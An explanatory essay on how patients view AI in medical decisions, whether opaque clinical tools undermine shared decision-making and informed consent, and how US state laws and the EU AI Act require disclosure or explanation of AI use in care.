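People were about as comfortable with an AI that decides as with one that advises, as long as a doctor could override it. That condition explains much of the apparent conflict between polls. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 US adults, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment. In the Gallup survey, 56% were comfortable with AI making such decisions if their doctor could change them. Attitudes may have shifted in the four years between the surveys, but "relied on" also suggests that the doctor does not check the AI's decisions.

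Patients trust doctors to catch a tool's mistakes, but in experiments doctors often fail to do so. Clinicians in Jabbour's study followed a biased model, and most of the radiologists in Dratsch's study followed wrong suggestions about mammograms. A formal right to override the tool protects a patient only if the doctor recognises the error. Respondents to the Gallup survey didn't have to consider how often doctors recognise such errors, and people might be less comfortable if they knew.

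Many of the German participants feared that doctors would rely too heavily on AI, especially when tired or stressed. They suggested that doctors should state their own diagnosis first and "not be primed by the AI's suggestion". In the experiment, this order removed the loss of trust. Ankolekar argues that clinicians who have already deferred to the tool may only be passing on its conclusion when they explain a decision. A patient could not tell from the explanation whether this had happened.

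Patients and researchers have therefore arrived at the same design, in which the doctor commits to an answer before seeing the tool's advice, but it offers less protection than patients may think. Committing first made the veterinary radiologists reject more good advice, and it did not stop the Danish physicians from combining the evidence badly. Doctors would also have to tell patients that they had worked in this order.

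Patients may think less of a doctor who openly disagrees with a tool. Shannon (2026), in *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*, describes an experiment in which people had a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a language model. Participants judged the doctor to be lazier and less certain if an AI disagreed. The experiment simulated only one kind of consultation, but it suggests that patients may lose confidence in a doctor who has to overrule a tool, even though they want doctors to be able to do so.

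### Poor care and distrust

In Rossi's survey, people who reported more discrimination in medical settings were less likely to trust the advice. The odds of trust were 17% lower for each standard deviation increase on the discrimination scale. Women also trusted the advice less than men, while people who were more confident with numbers or health information trusted it more. After accounting for discrimination and the other characteristics, the researchers found no significant difference in trust between Black and white participants.

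These differences applied to all the advice, including advice from a doctor without any tool. Rossi and colleagues did not test whether people who had experienced discrimination reacted more strongly to AI, so the survey does not show that they distrust AI in particular. Participants' comments suggest plenty of doubts about doctors. Some complained that doctors did not listen, or cared more about money than the patient's health. Concerns about making decisions together came up more often for doctors (8.4%) than for AI (3.7%).

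Poor care could make AI more attractive to patients. In the Pew survey, people who saw racial and ethnic bias as a problem in health care were more likely to think that AI would reduce it (51%) than make it worse (15%). Their hope is reasonable only if the tool itself treats groups fairly. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues mention wrist-worn heart monitors that are less accurate on dark skin. Being told that "your doctor has the final say" may do little to reassure a patient who has reason to fear bias, because they may distrust the doctor. They might learn more from the tool's results for patients like them. The Danish choice experiment suggests that the wider public also values testing for discrimination.

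### What clinicians think patients want

The doctors interviewed by Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues generally agreed that patients want accurate systems that clinicians can trust, and want a clinician, not a computer, to be responsible. These views fit the findings from the juries and surveys quite well. The doctors were less sure whether patients want explanations. Most said patients do not usually see their ECG or help interpret it. Others felt a duty to tell patients that an algorithm had contributed to a decision, and one thought an explainable tool would comfort patients by showing that doctors understood their machines.

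One doctor said that explaining things to patients makes them more anxious "nine times out of ten". The studies described here don't show whether this is true, because they measured trust and preference, not anxiety. The claim plausibly describes that doctor's experience, but it could lead doctors to withhold information that patients want. Doctors value explanations highly for themselves. In the survey by Wagner and Schlippe, 64% of doctors strongly agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnoses.

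Doctors may also underestimate how open patients are to AI. Gallup surveyed 1,007 clinicians, and Thompson reports that 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI making decisions that a doctor could override. This figure isn't directly comparable with the patients' 56%, though Thompson describes a 20-point gap between them. The 56% is the share of patients who are comfortable, and the 36% is the share of doctors who expect most of their patients to be. Still, nearly two thirds of doctors did not expect the majority that Gallup found, though that majority was slim, and a doctor whose patients are older or have been treated badly in the past might be right not to expect one.

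## Can a patient share in a decision that nobody can fully explain?

Surveys can show what patients want to hear about a tool, but not what a doctor owes them. To answer that second question, many ethicists start from shared decision-making, in which the clinician sets out the options and their likely results, the patient explains what matters to her, and they choose together. It is unclear whether they are still sharing the decision if part of the advice comes from a model that neither of them can follow.

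### The argument from shared decisions

The philosophers Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that opaque tools conflict with patient-centred medicine. On this view of medicine, doctors should treat patients as people with their own values, and as equal partners in decisions. Bjerring and Busch think a doctor who uses an opaque tool can still respect a patient's values, because the two can discuss them and look for another treatment if the tool's suggestion doesn't fit. They see the conflict in the demand for equal partnership. Their argument has five steps:

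1. To share in a decision, a patient needs reasons that she can understand and weigh.
2. She depends on her clinician to give her these reasons.
3. A clinician ought to follow a tool that is more accurate and better informed than any doctor.
4. Nobody, including the clinician, can find out why an opaque tool gave its advice.
5. A clinician who follows such a tool therefore cannot give the patient the reasons she needs, so she cannot fully share in the decision.

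Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient called Mary. A neural network trained on the records of millions of people estimates that she has a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. The network is far more accurate than any specialist, but it combines hundreds of facts about each patient in ways that nobody can connect with a biological cause. Mary asks why her risk is so high, and her doctor can only reply that the network is usually right.

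Bjerring and Busch then imagine that the network also ranks treatments and puts removing both breasts far above the hormone treatment Mary would prefer. Her doctor can describe each treatment's side effects but can't tell her why hormone treatment scored so badly. They accept that these cases are extreme, and claim only that the conflict grows as medicine relies more on opaque tools.

Amann and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion. They fear a return to paternalism, with patients as spectators, and call explainability an ethical prerequisite for tools that support critical decisions. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers from six years and found neither a consensus nor a trend in opinion.

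### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known reply in 2019. As Blackman and Veerapen recount, he argued that medicine knows too little about causes to demand explanations from its tools. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades, and researchers are still unsure how it works. London argued that careful testing is often a better guide than the theory meant to explain the results.

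The history of breast surgery supports him. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons removed the whole breast and the chest muscles because they believed that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. They could give every patient a clear reason for the operation, but trials later showed that less drastic surgery worked as well.

London also warned that preferring a less accurate tool puts patients at risk. Suppose an opaque tool detects 92% of cancers and an explainable one 89%. Among 1,000 patients with cancer, the explainable tool would miss 30 more.

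Bjerring and Busch answer that ordinary medicine is less opaque than it looks. When a family doctor uses a blood test without understanding it, some specialist does, whereas no such expert exists for an opaque network. Even if nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor can tell a patient what kinds of people took part in the trials and how they fared. A network, by contrast, might rely on an unintelligible mixture of education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy.

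Opaque tools can come with the same kind of information as drugs. Developers can report which patients' data they used to train and test a network. Blackman and Veerapen point out that a clinician can then compare a patient with that group, as they would with the participants in a drug trial.

A stronger objection, which Blackman and Veerapen quote from another author, concerns the choice of treatment. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but she knows that she chose it because the patient has bipolar disorder and lithium has helped people with that condition. If an opaque tool chooses the drug, she doesn't know which facts about the patient led to the choice. London's examples show that a patient can reasonably accept a treatment without knowing how it works, but not that he can reasonably accept it without a reason for choosing it in his case.

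### Trusting a reliable process

One possible reason is that the tool is reliable. Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend this answer, called "computational reliabilism", in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a program calculates a dose of chemotherapy, for example, the doctor needs evidence that its doses are usually right, but doesn't need to know how it calculates them.

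Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence. Developers can compare the program's results with known solutions and experimental data, and check that the results don't merely reflect an arbitrary feature of the model. Hospitals can look at the program's past successes and failures, and experts can judge it.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that post hoc explanations can take the place of such evidence, because the explanations come from a second program that users usually can't see into either. But by their own standard, a tool that has proved reliable deserves trust even if it isn't transparent, and the same applies to a method of explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a paper in the *Hastings Center Report*, also argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions. Durán and Jongsma's objection doesn't apply to a small interpretable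 model, which needs no second program to explain it.

More seriously, a process can be reliable in general but unreliable for a particular patient. If the chemotherapy program were right for 95% of patients but only 60% of those with kidney failure, the overall figure would mislead a patient with kidney failure. She needs to know how often the program is right for patients like her.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that a trustworthy result does not settle what to do. In their example, a tool predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) still see reasons for concern but welcome this distinction between believing a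 result and being justified in acting on it.

The distinction weakens the fifth step of Bjerring and Busch's argument. The baby's parents can discuss the dangers of treating and of waiting without knowing how the tool estimated the risk. They would share in the decision, although they would have to take that estimate on trust.

### The power to catch mistakes

Amann and colleagues accept that doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain, but deny that this excuses them from giving explanations when they can. Methods now exist that reveal at least the main features behind an AI tool's prediction. In their view, a hospital that doesn't use these methods knowingly weakens its physicians' ability to notice when the tool has misclassified a patient. They think performance alone can justify a tool only if no explanation is possible.

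This answer depends on the claim that explanations help physicians catch errors, which experiments on clinicians do little to support. In Jabbour's study, for instance, heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model. If an explanation doesn't help clinicians notice mistakes, the duty to prevent harm gives a hospital no reason to provide it.

An explanation of an AI's output may also be a poor reason to give a patient. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a study in which three neural networks classified brain scans for signs of Alzheimer's disease, each with an accuracy above 82%. The explanation method LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. Two hospitals using different networks might therefore give a patient the same diagnosis but different reasons for it.

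Blackman and Veerapen make the opposite mistake when they argue that requiring explainability will lower accuracy or, at best, leave it unchanged. They reason that explainable models are only some of all possible models, so the best of them cannot beat the best model overall. This is true of interpretable models, though on tabular data the best of them is often just as accurate. But a hospital can add a post hoc explanation without changing the model, so accuracy suffers only if the explanation misleads the clinician.

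### Deferring to an opaque adviser

Bjerring and Busch's third step, that clinicians ought to follow a superior tool, is also open to challenge. They compare following the tool to a family doctor adopting a specialist's reading of a scan. But the family doctor can ask the specialist for reasons, and may learn that the specialist did not know about the patient's earlier operation.

The philosophers Grote and Berens argued in 2020 that physicians who disagree with an opaque tool don't have enough evidence to justify deferring to it. Amann and colleagues endorse both this argument and Grote and Berens's warning that physicians may follow the tool anyway to avoid blame. This would be defensive medicine, which protects the doctor more than the patient.

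Grote and Berens are right that a physician can't examine how the tool reached its conclusion. But a good track record is also evidence, because when the physician and the tool disagree on a yes-or-no question, the more accurate of the two will usually be right. That is a reason to take the tool seriously, but not to assume it is right about a particular patient, since the physician may have information it lacks.

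If physicians have no general duty to defer to AI, they have more to share with patients. A doctor can say that the tool recommends surgery, that she would have recommended hormone treatment, and that the tool has usually been right when they disagreed. The patient can then ask for a second opinion or another test. The disagreement would be harder to discuss if the doctor had adopted the tool's answer without mentioning her own. Such disagreements are still debated, and *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) aims to move the debate "beyond opposition".

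### Are doctors' own reasons open to patients?

The argument also assumes that patients normally learn the reasons for their doctors' advice. But Cadario and colleagues found that people overestimate how well they understand a doctor's decisions, and some of the UK doctors who read ECGs called clinical judgement a black box. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why. When the doctor gives a reason, it may be one she thought of afterwards.

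Bjerring and Busch quote the view that people can at least put their reasons into words when asked. These reasons matter even if they don't describe what went on in the doctor's head, because they can still support the recommendation. If a doctor recommends hormone treatment and gives as the reason that the tumour has hormone receptors, the patient can ask to see the test result, and another doctor can confirm that such tumours respond to the drug.

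A doctor can often give reasons of this kind for advice that began with an opaque tool. At Duke, nurses looked through a patient's record for evidence of sepsis before they passed on a warning. The doctor has no such reason when the tool's output is the only evidence, as in Mary's case. Even then, many of the questions Mary might ask have answers outside the model:

| Mary's question | Where her doctor can look for an answer | Does it require an explanation of her result? |
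|---|---|---|
| What does 92% mean? | How many women with that score went on to develop the cancer | No |
| How often is the network wrong about women like me? | Its test results for similar patients | No |
| What can I do, and how would it affect my life? | Clinical trials and other patients' experience | No |
| Did it use the right facts about me? | Her record and the list of inputs | No, though it would show which facts to check first |
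| What raised my score? | A local explanation | Yes |
| What is causing my risk? | Medical research, if anyone knows | No, and the model might not reveal it |

When Mary asks why her risk is so high, she may want to know what is causing it or what evidence there is for it. Doctors often can't name the cause of a cancer, whether or not they use AI. Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque tools with idiopathic diagnoses, in which a doctor names a disease whose cause is unknown. Nobody argues that patients with these diagnoses can't consent to treatment.

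The comparison doesn't cover Mary's interest in the evidence, because a doctor who calls a disease idiopathic can still describe the symptoms and tests that led to the diagnosis. Mary could use such information to catch errors in her record, which might say that her mother had breast cancer when it was her aunt by marriage. Because the tool uses hundreds of inputs, she would be much more likely to find the mistake if it showed her which ones mattered most. This is a stronger argument for local explanations than the general claim that nobody can share in a decision without them.

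It also makes the first step of the original argument too demanding. Mary needs some reasons to decide, but she doesn't need every reason behind every figure. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, similarly argues that rigorous validation, together with other measures, can provide the kind of explainability that autonomy requires. Mary's choice would still be less informed than if someone could explain her score. Whether she should accept that depends on how good the evidence for the network is and how drastic the treatment would be.

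### When the tool's goal is not the patient's

A tool can also take a decision away from a patient by ranking treatments according to a goal she doesn't share. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist McDougall raised this objection to Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. She argued that if such a system's value judgements are fixed and hidden, "computer knows best" could replace "doctor knows best". She wanted tools to be value-flexible, meaning that they respond to each patient's goals.

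Consider two invented treatments for the same cancer:

| Outcome per 100 patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after five years | 60 | 52 |
| Severe side effects | 50 | 10 |

A tool that ranks treatments by survival will put treatment A ahead of treatment B. With A, eight more patients live another five years, but 40 more have severe side effects, which is five for each additional survivor. Some patients would accept this trade-off and others would not.

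The choice between A and B depends on how much weight the patient gives to severe side effects. Let surviving for five years have a value of 1, and let severe side effects reduce that value by s. The average value of A is then 0.60 − 0.50s, and that of B is 0.52 − 0.10s. The two are equal when s is 0.2. A patient for whom severe side effects would cancel out a tenth of the value of survival should choose A, while one for whom they would cancel out three tenths should choose B. Medical data cannot determine which patient's valuation is right.

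Amann and colleagues call explainability a necessary step towards value-flexible tools, because patients must know which variables influence a tool's output before they can judge whether its goals match theirs. But the variables don't reveal the goal in this example. If the tool predicts survival with a short formula based on age, tumour size and stage, the patient could read every term and still not learn that B has far fewer side effects, because the formula doesn't include them.

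Now suppose that the tool is completely opaque, but its screen displays the label "ranked by five-year survival" and the figures for both treatments. The patient can see what the ranking leaves out and choose B. Durán and Jongsma likewise trace the problem to a lack of choice, not to opacity, and recommend that tools offer several suitable treatments, with the risks and side effects of each.

For this remedy to work, the figures have to be accurate and the list of options has to be complete, including no treatment. Developers also have to know what the tool's goal is. If they train it to imitate specialists' choices, its rankings will reflect a mixture of those specialists' values that nobody has written down. The developers can't disclose the relative weight of survival and side effects, because they never set one. They could instead train the tool to predict each outcome separately and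 let the patient weigh them.

The philosopher Di Nucci objected to McDougall that advice is not a decision, since doctor and patient can reject it. Debrabander and Mertes (2021) revisit their exchange in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*. Di Nucci's distinction is correct, but people tend to favour the first answer they see, and a patient can hardly choose an option that nobody mentions. A value-flexible tool could ask for the patient's priorities before ranking the treatments, or show the outcomes without a ranking.

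### What informed consent requires

Informed consent is a patient's permission for a medical act, given freely and with an understanding of what it involves. The doctor usually has to explain the act's nature, risks and alternatives. *A dialectical lens for AI and medical humanities*, a 2026 paper, claims that opaque tools make consent a formality because patients cannot understand the logic behind their treatment plans. But Mary would be consenting to an operation rather than to the tool's calculation, so she needs to know what surgeons would remove, what could go wrong, what else she could do and how likely she is to need the operation at all. The tool affects the estimate of that likelihood, so its error rate matters to her consent.

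Amann and colleagues interpret the law as requiring doctors to explain a tool's underlying processes. They say doctors should at least be able to explain what the tool takes in, does and produces, and how it learned from examples. This minimum is a general description that a doctor could give even for an opaque neural network, and it doesn't include a reason for the patient's own result.

Blackman and Veerapen argue that consent doesn't depend on explanations of individual results. If a clinician uses the tool alongside other evidence, she can tell the patient how she reached her recommendation. If she has no other evidence, they argue, she couldn't assess an explanation anyway, so she would have to rely on the tool's track record. But a clinician without other evidence could still find some errors in an explanation. For example, a doctor who knows nothing about a rare disease could notice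 that the tool had used the wrong age.

In roughly half of American states, doctors must disclose what a reasonable physician would tell the patient, and in the others they must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen concluded that existing doctrine probably doesn't oblige doctors to mention AI in most cases, since they don't usually list the textbooks and colleagues they have consulted. Cohen saw a stronger case for disclosure if the patient asks about AI, if the tool is especially opaque or has an outsized role in the decision, or if it is meant to cut costs instead of improving care.

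### Should doctors have to mention the tool?

Doctors may have an ethical duty to tell patients when they use AI, even if the law of consent doesn't require it. The philosopher Hatherley disputes this in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* He is unconvinced by four arguments for the duty: that the tools carry risks, that patients have a right to refuse them, that patients would find the information relevant, and that patients' autonomy depends on being told. He also warns that compulsory disclosure could harm patients, because hospitals and developers might use it to avoid accountability for harm the tools cause.

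Hatherley's warning is plausible. A patient who signs a form saying "AI may contribute to your care" learns almost nothing, but the hospital may later claim that she accepted the risk. She also can't test the software. Hospitals and regulators are responsible for making sure it is safe, even if she has signed the form.

However, the warning is more a reason not to treat disclosure as a waiver than a reason not to disclose. A law could require doctors to tell patients about a tool while stating that disclosure doesn't reduce anyone's liability. Not telling patients also has risks. Amann and colleagues point out that a patient who later discovers the role of an opaque tool may challenge the recommendation and ask for an explanation that the doctor can't give. She may also wonder whether the doctor left out anything else.

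The argument from a right to refuse is harder to assess. Ploug and Holm, whom Bjerring and Busch cite, have argued that patients may withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment. If patients have this right, they need to be told when AI is involved so that they can use it. But the right makes more sense for a tool that suggests a diagnosis or treatment than for one that sharpens an image, because a hospital can't easily let a patient opt out of software that helps to produce every scan.

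Surveys suggest that most patients consider the use of AI relevant, but doctors don't always have a duty to disclose what patients would like to know. The case for disclosure is strongest when the information could change what the patient does. If a tool only confirmed what the doctor had already found, a mention may be enough, or even unnecessary. If it changed the recommendation, contradicted the doctor or provided the main evidence for serious treatment, the patient has good reason to want to know, because she might ask for a second opinion. The doctor should then tell her how the tool contributed to the decision, as well as that it was used.

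### The right to be told

Lawmakers have begun to create such duties, but their scope varies widely:

| Law | Start date | What patients receive |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 3030 | 1 January 2025 | Notice that generative AI produced a message about their clinical information, and instructions for contacting a person |
| Texas, SB 1188 | 1 September 2025 | Notice that a practitioner uses AI for diagnostic purposes |
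| Texas, HB 149 | 1 January 2026 | Notice of AI used in relation to a health care service or treatment |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Originally 2 August 2026 | An explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision |

California's law covers messages from health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices, but not administrative ones such as appointment reminders. It requires no notice if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. It also doesn't apply to a doctor who consults a diagnostic tool and then speaks to the patient, so it wouldn't entitle Mary to be told about the network.

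In Texas, Mary's doctor would have to tell her that AI was used. SB 1188 requires this disclosure when AI makes recommendations on diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record. It also requires the practitioner to review the records that AI creates. Under HB 149, the provider must give notice no later than the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. But the notice required by HB 149 is a statement that a person is interacting with an AI system, which suits a chatbot better than a score on a doctor's screen. Neither law entitles Mary to a reason for her result.

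Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a right to an explanation, but it applies to few clinical tools. It covers people subject to a decision based on the output of a system in the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes software for emergency calls and systems that sort emergency patients by urgency or assess eligibility for public health services, but not diagnosis or treatment in general. Most diagnostic software is high-risk under a separate rule for medical devices that need an outside assessment, so Article 86 doesn't cover it.

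Someone whom an emergency department wrongly sent to the back of the queue could therefore have a right to an explanation, while Mary would not. The hospital or other organisation using the system would have to give a clear and meaningful explanation, but the article doesn't require it to reveal the model's inner workings. "The software rated your symptoms as non-urgent, and the nurse accepted this after checking your pulse" might meet much of this requirement.

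It is less clear when patients can start using this right. The July 2026 amendment postponed the duties in the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is not in that chapter. But Article 86 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. If the amendment also postponed the rules for classifying them, patients may have to wait until 2 December 2027.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain decisions made solely by automated means. That right does not apply when a doctor forms her own judgement. In 2023, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose doctors almost always approve an AI tool's suggestions.
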